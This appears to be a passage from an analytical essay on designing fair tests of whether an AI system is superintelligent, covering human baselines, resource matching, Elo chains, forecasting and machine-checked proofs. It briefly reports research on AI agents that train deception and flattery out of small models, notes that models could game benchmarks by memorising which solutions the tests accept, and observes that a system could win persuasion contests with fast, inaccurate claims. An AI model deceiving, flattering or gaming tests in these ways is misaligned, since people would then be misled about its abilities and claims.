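The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that a system can fail at easy tasks and still be very intelligent. They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and subhuman at others, sometimes within one field. A system that writes brilliant research plans may also make mistakes that no child would make. Some critics will cite such failures against a claim of superintelligence, although they have nothing to do with the protocol. This objection assumes that all minds lie on a single line from less to more intelligent, so that failing an easy task puts a system near the bottom. An image classifier that confuses a strawberry with a toy poodle has a blind spot, but people have blind spots too, as optical illusions show, and nobody concludes from these that humans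 lack general intelligence.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right about isolated errors, but a company could use their argument to excuse any failure as a sign of how strange S is. They apply the same rule to successes, so the company would also have to stop drawing conclusions about other fields from a spectacular proof in mathematics. They also think that a general superintelligence, better than people at virtually everything, is much less likely than a patchy system that far exceeds people in some ways and falls short in others. A company that uses this excuse often enough is therefore admitting that its system is patchy.

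The protocol for S specifies in advance which failures would refute the claim. A failure in chemistry, one of the ten fields, would refute it, but mistaking strawberries for poodles would not. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that any formula for combining different abilities into one score is arbitrary, because an equally plausible formula with other weights would give a very different result. This is a good reason to require S to pass in every field rather than on average, since an average over the ten fields is one such formula.

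### A lead that does not close

If S passes, the company will probably want to say that it is qualitatively better than the specialists. "Qualitatively better" is vague, but a test could refute the claim if the term means that S keeps its lead even when the baseline (the people or systems it competes with) gets more time, people or tools.

Suppose S wins 75% of comparisons with the original teams. The testers then give new teams 80 hours per person, and others 160. If S's win rate falls to 66% and then to 57%, each doubling has lowered it by nine points, and on that trend it would reach 50% before the specialists had 300 hours each. S would still be useful, because few laboratories can spend that long on a plan, but its advantage would be speed. If the win rates are 75%, 74% and 76% instead, the extra time is not helping the teams catch up.

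No experiment can show that a lead would never close, so the company has to state the most time, people and tools its claim allows the opposing team. This might be four times the hours, four times the people and any software except S, since a team with access to S could hand in S's plan. If S's win rate falls to 50% anywhere within those limits, the claim of a qualitative advantage is wrong. If the win rate stays above 50% throughout, the claim holds up to those limits but is untested beyond them. The testers should vary time and tools as well as team size, since a team of twelve may do no better than a team of three just because it is harder to coordinate.

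### Deutsch's argument that minds differ only in speed and memory

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing, thinks that every such lead must close eventually. His argument, which he gave in an interview with Patel, in *David Deutsch*, has roughly four premises:

1. A human brain is a universal computer, so with enough time and memory it can run any program that any computer can run.
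2. Every other mind also runs on a computer of some kind, so its hardware can outdo a brain only in speed and memory.
3. People can make up any shortfall in speed and memory by adding the same technology to their own thinking.
4. Whatever one mind can explain, another can come to understand if it acquires the right software, which for people includes knowledge, language and culture.

He concludes that artificial minds and human minds have the same range, and can differ in how fast they cover it.

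The first premise is true of an idealised brain. A patient person with enough paper can carry out any program by hand, but Deutsch concedes that speed sets real limits. Some route-planning problems would take anyone longer than the age of the universe to solve. The second premise assumes that a computer can imitate whatever a mind does physically. Many scientists accept this, though nobody has proved it.

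Patel doubts the third premise, because nobody can yet expand a brain's memory or speed at will. Running a program is also different from understanding what it does. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes a passage in which Deutsch cites Einstein's remark that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was alone. A commenter on that post replied that he could build a gigantic computer that simulates a human being in the finest physical detail, see proof that it did so, and still not understand it in the usual sense. Mathematicians have a milder form of this problem with the Riemann proof, which their computers have checked line by line but which they can't yet explain.

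The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. alanf, a LessWrong user who defends Deutsch, insists that being able to explain anything is a different property from being able to compute anything. This distinction answers the objection about running programs, but it also means that the computer science behind the first premise can't establish the fourth. Patel tested the fourth premise by asking whether the 21 to 24% of Americans who score at the lowest level in a literacy survey, and can't, for example, add up a bank deposit slip, could explain quantum computing. Deutsch said yes, if they acquired the right culture and wanted to learn, because their difficulty is in software, not hardware. He may be right, but in that case differences in software can last a lifetime, and S could have that kind of lead over every living specialist.

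Deutsch even guesses that intricate changes to an ape's neurons could give it a fully human intellect. If so, apes and humans have the same range too, yet people still outperform unmodified apes at every kind of research. So even if the argument is sound, S could still keep a lead at every allowance a tester could provide. Such a lead wouldn't refute Deutsch, because he could always answer that the teams needed more time.

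OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked David Deutsch about a future GPT-8 that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had picked that problem and how it had solved it. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* dates their meeting to 24 September 2025. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing, according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, although they were discussing general intelligence rather than superintelligence. The Riemann proof would not qualify, because people picked the problem.

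### Aliman's baseline of all humanity

Nadisha-Marie Aliman of Utrecht University also thinks that nobody can build a superintelligence, but for nearly the opposite reason to Deutsch, who thinks a machine could have everything a human mind has. In *Acentric Intelligence*, she argues that no algorithm can create a fundamentally new explanation of the universe, and that no civilisation can reliably build something superintelligent relative to itself. She also argues that the only acceptable baseline is human civilisation as a whole, because a system that beats a chosen group has surpassed only that group.

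She has a point about S, because even three hundred specialists are not all of humanity, and a company whose system wins the test should say which people it beat. But Bostrom's definition of superintelligence refers to the best human performance in each field. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote him using a different term, "strong superintelligence", for a level vastly above humanity's combined abilities. Aliman's baseline suits that term, but it leaves an experimenter without a comparison group, because in her scheme people evaluate the machine and never attempt the same tasks under the same conditions.

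Aliman says what would refute her claim. Someone would have to provide a new and better explanation of how the machine works and why an algorithm can be creative. The machine would then have to produce several paradigm-changing breakthroughs in a row, faster than humanity could. Aliman's *Condensation of Algorithmic Supremacy Claims* illustrates their size with examples such as climbing the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by the energy they harness, and creating a new universe in a laboratory.

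Her theory therefore meets Popper's criterion, but hardly any realistic event could threaten it. A machine that cured every cancer might not count against it. Neither would a machine that created a universe, if its makers couldn't explain how the machine worked, because Aliman holds that an experiment alone can never refute a theory. This turns Duhem's problem into a permanent defence. The definition she and Kester propose is even stricter, since it demands arbitrarily many breakthroughs, so no finite series could meet it. Anyone who wanted to settle the matter with her would have to agree with her on a smaller result that would count seriously against the theory.

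### Whether computability theory rules out a test

A last objection is that no test could work even in principle. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) warn in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* that "we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived". They start from the halting problem, for which Turing and Alonzo Church showed that no general procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

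Alfonseca and colleagues first apply this to safety. Suppose a checker could tell whether any given program will harm people. For any program T, we could write a new program that runs T and, once T has finished, harms people. The new program does harm only if T stops, so the checker's verdict on it would show whether T stops. Since T could be any program, the checker would have solved the halting problem, so no such checker can exist. Rice's theorem extends this result to every property of what programs compute, provided that some programs have the property and others lack it. Alfonseca and colleagues count displaying superintelligence among those properties.

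The theorem rules out a single procedure that gives the right answer for all programs. People can still find the answer for particular programs, often easily, for example by running one and seeing it stop. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss the busy beaver problem, the problem of finding the most symbols a program of a given size can write before stopping. No general procedure solves it, but when they wrote, mathematicians already had exact answers for machines with up to four states. In 2024 an online collaboration proved the answer for five states.

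The result is also not specific to superintelligence. The paper's formal definition requires a superintelligent machine to be able to simulate a universal computer, which an ordinary laptop can do apart from its limited memory. The same theorem implies that no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it adds columns of numbers correctly, but accountants can still test the software they use.

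The test of S involves one system, a fixed allowance of computing time, a limited number of topics and a known risk of error. It can't guarantee how S would perform on topics that nobody gave it. But if the testers draw the topics at random from each field, they can use the win rate on those topics to estimate the win rate across the field, and they can calculate the margin of error.

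## Choosing the humans or systems to compare against

In the claim about S, the opponents are teams of three specialists with 40 working hours each. S would win more often against first-year students, but the result would reveal little about its ability. It might lose nearly every comparison with the best chemists alive, if they had a year and a large staff, and still plan research better than most professionals. A win rate of 60% therefore has no fixed meaning until the two sides agree on who the opponents are, how long they have and what they may use.

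### What a win over each baseline supports

The easiest people to recruit are ordinary members of a profession. A system that beats the median professional can probably take over part of the profession's work, but the win would be weak evidence of superintelligence because Bostrom's definition refers to the best humans. OpenAI's GDPval compared models with professionals who had an average of fourteen years' experience, on tasks from 44 occupations. The professionals still won most of their comparisons with the best model of 2025, as *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) points out.

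Beating the top specialists in a field would support the claim that S is better than the best humans in that field. But top specialists are scarce and busy, and with only three or four of them, one person having a bad week could change the result.

A top specialist may lose only because the task is too broad for one person. Planning a cancer trial, for example, takes a clinician, a statistician and someone who knows the drug. A model trained on the literature of all three fields has an advantage over each of them alone, but it may not have that advantage over the three together. A win over a team supports the stronger claim that S does better than people who have divided the work among themselves.

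The opponents could also be people using AI tools. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI researchers mostly test machines alone against people alone, which doesn't measure how much people can achieve with a machine's help. If S beats unaided specialists but only draws with specialists who use last year's models, it adds little to what people could already do. But Margondai and colleagues conclude from past experiments that a careless combination of person and machine often does worse than the better of the two alone. The testers should therefore let the teams practise with the tools and decide for themselves when to use them.

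An earlier AI system is the easiest opponent to use, because it can repeat a task a thousand times without fatigue. Beating it shows that S is better than its predecessor, but not how S compares with people, unless somebody has already compared the predecessor with them.

### How far the best expert is above the average one

"Better than experts" is vague because experts differ so much in skill. Suppose that specialists' skill at planning chemistry research follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about two thirds of them score between 85 and 115. The more specialists we draw at random, the higher we should expect the best of them to score.

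| Specialists drawn | Expected lead of the best over the average | Expected score of the best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 standard deviations | 100 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 113 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 123 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 138 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 149 |

Suppose S scores 130, two standard deviations above the average specialist. It would have about a 79% chance of beating all ten specialists in a random sample, and if it did, the company could truthfully announce that S had outperformed every expert in the test. But about 2.3% of specialists score above 130, or around 23 in a field of 1,000. If research skill is less evenly spread than a bell curve, with a few people far ahead of everyone else, the best specialists would lead S by even more.

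The best of ten attempts also differs from an attempt by the best of ten people, because a high score is partly luck. If luck spreads the scores as widely as skill does, the top scorer among ten would be expected to score about 133, but half of her lead over the average would be luck, and her skill would be only about 116. She would probably do worse on a second test. Testers who want the best people should therefore choose them by their earlier record. If testers instead use the best of several attempts, whether by people or by the machine, they should say so.

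### Recruitment, pay and practice

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) repeats a complaint from a 2025 paper by Wei and co-authors on human baselines, that companies describe models as "above human average" without making clear how expert the humans were. STREAM is a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, but its rules on baselines would suit any field. Under these rules, a company should report who the people were, how it recruited them and got them to perform, what they scored, and how their test differed from the machine's. If it used no human baseline, it should explain why and offer another comparison. Because the rules cover only reporting, a company could follow all of them with a weak baseline, but readers would be able to see the weakness.

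STREAM also requires companies to describe how they got the model to perform at its best. In a sample passage that McCaslin and colleagues wrote to illustrate good reporting, six full-time researchers spend eight weeks on this. A fair test needs similar care in helping the humans perform at their best.

To recruit the teams that S will be compared against, the testers list the strongest candidates in each field before sending any invitations, and publish how many declined. Otherwise the teams may consist of whoever was available. Part of the pay should be a bonus for each plan that the judges prefer to S's, since a specialist on a flat fee loses nothing by handing in a mediocre plan and has less reason to use all 40 hours. The teams also need practice topics, because the company has had months to adjust S's prompt. The two sides agree beforehand what happens if a team gives up, since the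 specialists who are too busy to finish may also be the best.

### MAI-DxO and the doctors without search engines

Deciding which tools to allow is harder, because a tool that people use every day may also contain the answers. Microsoft faced this problem when it tested MAI-DxO, a system for diagnosing difficult cases. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) used 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which publishes them because they are hard and instructive. Each case opens with two or three sentences about the patient. The doctor or machine asks questions and orders tests, and a language model with access to the case file reveals only what is requested. The doctor or machine then commits to a single diagnosis, and another language model marks it.

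The baseline was 21 physicians from the United States and Britain with a median of 12 years' experience. Working alone on the 56 newest cases, they got 19.9% right on average, and the best of them got 41%. MAI-DxO scored between 80% and 85.5% in its main settings. Those scores cover all 304 cases, but the AI systems generally did a little better on the newest 56, so the difference in cases didn't favor them.

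Nori and colleagues did not allow the physicians to use search engines, language models or any other online medical information. They had a good reason, since the published cases are online and a search could turn up the answer. But doctors at work look things up and consult colleagues. All 21 physicians were generalists, 17 of them in primary care, and would normally refer many such patients to a specialist. They had no time limit but were told to complete as many cases as possible, and they spent an average of only 11.8 minutes on each.

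MAI-DxO, by contrast, has one language model play a panel of five doctors, one of whom argues against the leading diagnosis. In its most accurate setting, several panels work in parallel and another panel chooses the final answer. OpenAI's o3 model scored 78.6% without any panel, so teamwork doesn't explain MAI-DxO's lead over the physicians. Extra medical tests don't explain it either, because one setting of MAI-DxO reached 79.9% with tests and visits costing about $2,400 per case, less than the $2,963 the physicians spent.

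The missing aids, the missing specialists and the short time could therefore explain part of the gap. At 60 percentage points, the gap may well be too large for them to explain fully, but the experiment can't show whether it is. It supports the claim that, on unusually hard cases, MAI-DxO beats a lone generalist working from memory. Nori and colleagues themselves ask whether the right comparison is with individual physicians or with "entire hospital-like teams of generalists and specialists".

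An earlier contest has a similar limit. *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023) reports that a model's list of ten possible diagnoses included the correct one 59.1% of the time, compared with 33.6% for clinicians without assistance. These figures aren't comparable with MAI-DxO's, because it is much easier to include the correct diagnosis in a list of ten than to give it as a single final answer.

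A better baseline could let physicians look things up without finding the answers to the test cases. Epoch AI gave the models in its Erdős test an offline library of papers instead of internet access. Microsoft could similarly have given physicians an offline library of textbooks and journals, with the test cases removed, and let a generalist consult specialists.

### Anthropic's automated researchers and the 28 humans

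People can also be at a disadvantage because they get fewer tries. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents look for ways to train unwanted behaviors out of small language models, including deceiving users, flattering them and complying with disguised harmful requests. Five agents, each running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one behavior at a time for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one chip, saw the score and tried again. The agents could also read each other's results.

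The human baseline was 28 researchers who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and had each written a paper on at least one of the problems. They had up to eight hours to describe a method. They could use AI to find papers and write up the idea, but the concept had to be their own. Chen and colleagues then implemented and scored the 30 submitted ideas, which covered seven of the ten habits. The researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing the scores.

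On all seven habits, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the agents' best method was chosen from roughly 150 scored methods, while the humans had submitted about four ideas per habit. If people and agents were equally good, and the quality of every idea came from the same normal distribution, we would expect the best of 150 to be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average and the best of four about 1.0. The agents would then win by about 1.6 standard deviations just because they had more attempts. Noise in the scoring adds to this gap, since the top score of 150 is likely to be partly luck.

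Chen and colleagues acknowledge both the bias and the ban on revisions, and write that they "do not treat this as a direct comparison". They also doubt that their recruits were the strongest available, because researchers at leading AI companies may have more time, resources and incentive. They think the result supports dividing the work so that agents find many promising methods and people refine them. An agent costs about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, which favours this arrangement.

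Another experiment in the same study comes closer to a controlled comparison. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from the human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The agents and literature were the same in both groups, and the two groups did about equally well. So the human ideas didn't help as starting points, though the agents were free to abandon an idea after giving it a fair try. To find out whether the agents are better researchers than people, Chen and colleagues would have to give people the same 48 hours and the same chips, and show them a score after every attempt.

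### TasteVal and matched conditions

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) matched the conditions much more closely. It tests one part of AI research: deciding which experiment to run next and what to conclude from it. The person or model describes an experiment in words. A coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 then writes the program, runs it on a single H100, a powerful AI chip, and reports the results. Each participant gets the same agent, 40 hours of chip time and 120 hours of elapsed time. The coding agent isn't told whether it is working for a person or a model, so it can't favour either.

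Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts with experience directly related to the tasks, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Before starting, each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading up on the field. They could not use AI to help design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks, and the best attempt became the baseline.

The main measure is how efficiently the model uses chip time compared with an expert. A model that needs 20 hours of chip time to match a score that took the expert 40 has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 reached 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so it was probably better than the experts, though it's unclear by how much. The baseline favored the humans, because Jaffe and Sherburn averaged the model's runs but kept only the best human attempt for each task. With 24 experts on eight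 tasks, however, that is typically the best of three people, which on a bell curve would be less than one standard deviation above the average.

At equal chip time, an expert's run cost an average of $9,123, including salary, and a run by Opus 5.5 cost $282. The model could have made 32 runs for the cost of one expert run. With a budget of $282, an expert could have worked for less than two and a half hours at the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn count as salary. Whether to match chip time or cost depends on whether the test is meant to show who chooses experiments better or whom a laboratory should hire. The company behind S therefore has to state which resources its claim holds equal.

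Jaffe and Sherburn also compare the newest models with an earlier one, Claude Opus 5.0. Once a model passes the expert's final score, a direct comparison with the expert measures only how quickly the model reached that score and ignores anything it achieves afterwards. To put the new model on the human scale, they multiply its efficiency relative to Opus 5.0 by Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the experts. If Opus 5.0 were 1.2 times as efficient as the experts and a new model were twice as efficient as Opus 5.0, the new model would get 2.4. This extends the scale beyond the range of human results, but it assumes that the ratios can be multiplied, which becomes harder to check as models move further ahead of people.

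### A high rank from many attempts

A contest with thousands of strong human competitors seems to offer a ready-made baseline. In *ALE-Bench*, Imajuku, Horie and colleagues (2025) tested models on 40 past programming contests run by the Japanese company AtCoder. The contestants write programs for problems such as planning delivery routes, where nobody knows the best answer. OpenAI's o4-mini-high had four hours per problem to write a program and improve it after seeing its score. The model's contest rating of 2104 would have put it in the top 11.8% of human contestants.

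Its average performance, however, was only in the top 22.3%. AtCoder designed the rating to encourage people to take risks, so a very good result raises it a lot and a poor one has little effect. The model scored at least 2400 on 5.0% of problems, slightly more than the 4.0% for people with similar ratings. But it scored at least 1600 on only 32.5% of problems, compared with 56.2% for those people.

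The model also wrote more than 100 programs per problem, which no human contestant could realistically do. A trial of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on ten of the problems shows the effect of writing many programs more clearly. With expert advice in its instructions, the model's average performance was in the top 46.7% of contestants. Imajuku and colleagues then added a search that generated and refined many candidate programs in parallel, and its average performance rose to the top 6.8%. The cost per problem rose from $11 to $100 while the price of each response fell slightly, so the model produced roughly ten times as many responses.

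Winning this way is fair, and a delivery company wouldn't care how many programs the model had discarded. But it is closer to Bostrom's collective superintelligence than to his quality superintelligence. If S writes 1,000 plans and submits the best, its win rate reflects its skill at writing plans and choosing among them, as well as the company's computing budget.

### Giving the baseline 1, 4 and 16 times the resources

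The AtCoder contests also suggest that an AI may do worse against people who get more time. Some contests last about four hours and others one to two weeks. The model o4-mini-high, given four hours in either case, averaged 1677 in the short contests and 1307 in the long ones. The problems differ too, so the extra time may not explain the drop. Margondai and colleagues cite a comparison on AI research tasks, RE-Bench, that gave both sides equal time. The best AI agents scored about four times as high as human experts in two hours, but only half as high in 32 hours. A company that tested only at two hours would have reported a large lead for the AI. Those results come from a 2025 report, and newer agents may keep their lead for much longer.

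To test whether S has a qualitative advantage, meaning a lead that does not close, the testers can hold S fixed and vary the teams. S writes one plan for each topic, and the judges compare it with plans from four kinds of team. The testers assign specialists to the teams at random and don't tell the judges which kind of team wrote a plan. The table shows the design, with two invented sets of results.

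| Team | Total working hours | S's win rate if the gap closes | S's win rate if it levels off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 people, 40 hours each | 120 | 75% | 75% |
| 3 people, 160 hours each | 480 | 62% | 69% |
| 12 people, 40 hours each | 480 | 64% | 71% |
| 12 people, 160 hours each | 1,920 | 49% | 68% |

The largest team has 16 times the working hours of the smallest. In the column where the gap closes, S no longer leads against the largest team. In the other column, S loses several points after the first fourfold increase in hours but almost none after the second. Testing extra hours and extra people separately shows which of them helps. At $150 an hour, one plan from the largest team costs $288,000, so the testers could probably afford only a few.

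When plotting the results, the testers should convert win rates into rating points, as in chess, because a win rate can't rise above 100%. If S wins 99%, 97% and 91% of its comparisons as the working hours go from 1 to 4 to 16 times the original, the lead seems to barely shrink at first. In rating points, it falls from about 800 to 600 to 400, or 200 for each fourfold increase in hours. On that trend, it would disappear at 256 times the original hours.

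Even a real plateau could have causes other than S being more intelligent. Members of the larger teams may have stopped trying once they had a respectable plan. The plans may have become so good that the judges couldn't see further improvement, which would have kept S's lead from shrinking even if the teams' plans were still getting better. The specialists may also have lacked a tool that would have helped them more than another thousand hours of work.

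A very large speed advantage can also produce a plateau. A chess engine that examines millions of positions a second would still beat a grandmaster given 16 times the usual time, and it owes much of its strength to that speed. To investigate this, the testers can also cut S's resources, perhaps to a quarter and then a sixteenth of its computing budget, and finally to a single draft. If S's win rate against the original teams falls from 75% to 50% when it has only one draft, its lead came from the number of drafts. If it still wins 75%, the testers can rule out that explanation.

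## Choosing tasks that can be scored above human level

The company behind S could complain that expert judges fail to recognise when a research plan is far better than their own. Manheim illustrates this problem with computer chess in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*. Suppose researchers in 1970 had asked grandmasters to grade the moves of chess programs. The grades would have matched the programs' strength for decades, because a grandmaster can easily spot a weaker player's blunders. By the late 1990s the method would have stopped working, since the moves grandmasters prefer aren't always the ones that win. Ten years later every serious engine was better than the best humans, and a grandmaster's grades would have been meaningless.

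Human grading therefore fails at about the level where superintelligence would begin. This should also worry S's critics, since judges who can't follow a plan may be impressed by nonsense. Both sides have a reason to prefer tasks that can be scored without human opinion.

### Ceilings and faulty answer keys

Every test has a ceiling, a level of performance above which it can't measure further improvement. Manheim notes that AI systems and the best humans both get full marks on some of the hardest mathematics contests, so those contests can't show that one is much better than the other. The speed limit sets a different kind of ceiling for self-driving cars. They have fewer accidents than human drivers, but because they obey the limit, nobody knows whether they would still be safer at twice the speed.

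Mistakes in the answer key lower the ceiling further. SWE-bench Verified, for example, is a set of 500 programming tasks from real software projects, and a model solves a task if its code passes the project's tests. In February 2026 OpenAI reported that it had audited 138 tasks that models often failed, and that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions. A flawless programmer who failed all 82 of these tasks would score about 84%. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the tasks in training, so a model could beat the flawless programmer by remembering which solution the tests accept. Epoch AI likewise had to address errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, its set of very hard mathematics problems, when it corrected the set in June 2026.

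In medicine, the answer key is often just what experts thought. Suppose experts find cancer in 50 of 1,000 scans, and S finds it in the same 50 and in ten others. By the experts' key, S has raised ten false alarms. If all ten patients turn out to have cancer a year later, S found 60 cases out of 60 and the experts found 50. Manheim doubts that anyone would bother to check. To find out, a tester has to wait the year and score both S and the experts by what happened to the patients.

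### Contests and Elo ratings

A chess game needs no grader, because the rules determine who won. The physicist Arpad Elo devised the rating system that chess players use to turn such results into a scale. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

Two players with equal Elo ratings each have an expected score of 0.5 per game. With a lead of 400 points, the stronger player's expected score is 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, which means ten points for every one the opponent gets. Each further 400 points multiplies that ratio by ten, so a lead of 800 gives 100 to 1, or about 0.99, and a lead of 1,200 gives 1,000 to 1, or about 0.999.

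Matches against humans stop being informative once engines are much stronger than any human. An engine rated 800 points above the world champion would be expected to drop one point in 100 games, and an engine rated 1,200 points above would drop a tenth of a point. A 100-game match against the champion could hardly distinguish the two engines, but if they played each other, the better one would win by about 91 to 9.

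A chain of opponents can measure skill far above any human's. If engine A scores 91% against the human champion, B scores 91% against A, and C scores 91% against B, then C is about 1,200 Elo points above the champion, even if the two never play each other. According to Manheim, this kind of ranking showed that engines became wildly better than the best grandmasters only about a decade after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A grandmaster might not have been able to tell this just by playing against the engines.

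The chain is reliable only if skill adds up from one link to the next, and sometimes it doesn't. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, a Go engine that plays far above human level. Their program won most of its games against KataGo, but amateurs could beat it. A chain that ran through those games would have placed the amateurs above KataGo. Testers can guard against this by having each system play many different opponents.

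A contest also measures only the skill that its rules reward, and most intellectual work has no such rules. Judges could compare S's research plans with those of an earlier model, and the earlier model's plans with those of specialists. This would compare S with the specialists indirectly, but each comparison would still depend on judges who can tell which plan is better.

### Forecasting tournaments

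Forecasting covers far more subjects than games do, and the answers come from events. The tester asks how likely an event is, records the reply and waits for the outcome. The usual measure is the Brier score, (*f* − *o*)², where *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25 every time.

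Forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating their confidence. If an event has a 70% chance, someone who says 70% can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, where lower is better, and someone who says 90% can expect 0.25. Nobody can expect to do better than 0.21 on that question, however intelligent they are. Chance therefore limits how well anyone can score, and for most questions nobody knows the limit. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* gives the example of weather forecasts, which become random after about 15 days. A superintelligent forecaster might therefore score only slightly better than the best humans.

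Testers could instead measure how far ahead a system can predict events. Superforecasters are the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, cited by Hindustan Times, found that they predicted events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days away. A system that did as well at 1,500 days as superforecasters do at 300 would have a large and easily understood advantage, but the test would take over four years.

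Forecasting questions have to be about events that haven't happened yet. Lee and colleagues report that claims in 2024 that models forecast nearly as well as superforecasters failed under scrutiny, partly because the models' training data covered some of the events or their searches could return later articles. Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, argues that developers can't train a model on answers that don't exist yet, and that the questions can always be made harder.

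In live tests, the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best humans. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several systems' scores on its benchmark were no longer statistically distinguishable from those of superforecasters. On 5 September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament with hundreds of entrants, for the first time. Its developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours on it. According to Hindustan Times, the human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters.

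Metaculus also compares bots directly with its ten professional forecasters, who are closer to the baseline that a claim of superintelligence needs. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots scored 20.03 points per question below the professionals in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 below in spring 2026 and 0.26 below in summer 2026. The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still outranked every individual bot.

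Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares this year's AI with superforecasters' 2024 forecasts, which they made largely alone and rarely updated, although teams do better. Good Judgment sells superforecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute itself warns that the comparison grows less reliable over time and plans a new human round. Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price works as a probability. Forecasts by an older model, GPT-4.5, correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it could see. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous forum writer, calculated that by 11 August none of ForecastBench's 527 entrants had beaten the market price they received, after allowing for the number of entrants. The superforecasters hadn't either. Forecasters who stay close to the market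 will look equally good, so a test of S should either hide the prices or require S to beat them.

Forecasting success may also not carry over to the questions that matter most to decision-makers. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the stock market, in a test about a year earlier. It also reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Clay Institute's Millennium Problems that year. An AI proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, followed. One such surprise doesn't show that the forecast was bad, since events with a 5% chance do happen, but Astral Codex Ten describes a long run of forecasts that underestimated AI.

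### Persuasion and real donations

A tester can measure the effects of some skills within minutes. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could raise more money than professional canvassers. They recruited 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children, and paid them £140 an hour, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the best. Members of the public chatted by text with either a canvasser or Claude Opus 4.6, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. A control group chatted about something else.

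The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The researchers could count the money, so nobody had to judge whose arguments were better. When the researchers asked the same people to decide on another donation about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect.

Experiments on political opinions in the same study help explain the lead. The AI beat 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who had chosen the topics themselves. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply with almost no delay, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write at human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it (estimated difference 0.0 points, confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). In Bostrom's terms, writing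 more in less time is the advantage of a speed superintelligence. The result covers only text, and canvassers might do better in person.

A measured outcome can reward something other than the ability the tester cares about. In the opinion experiments, persuasiveness depended heavily on how many factual claims a speaker made, and accurate and inaccurate claims worked about equally well. A system could therefore win by making things up quickly. A plan full of confident claims might persuade the judges in the test of S in the same way.

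### Machine-checked proofs and programs

A proof checker can score answers to problems that no human has solved, such as the Riemann hypothesis and the Erdős conjectures, because checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. People have relied on computer checking for decades. The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no neighbouring countries match. Its 1976 proof has too many cases to work through by hand. Hector Zenil of King's College London points out in Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) that the only way to verify the proof is to run the program it relies on, or to have another program check it.

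A proof is either valid or not, so one theorem gives only a pass or a fail. Some problems have a finer scale that continues past the human record. The standard method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (tables of numbers) takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes 49, and in 2025 AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, found one that takes 48. Anyone can confirm this by writing out the algebra. If S found a method that takes 45, the score would show how far S had gone beyond both records, even if nobody understood how S found it.

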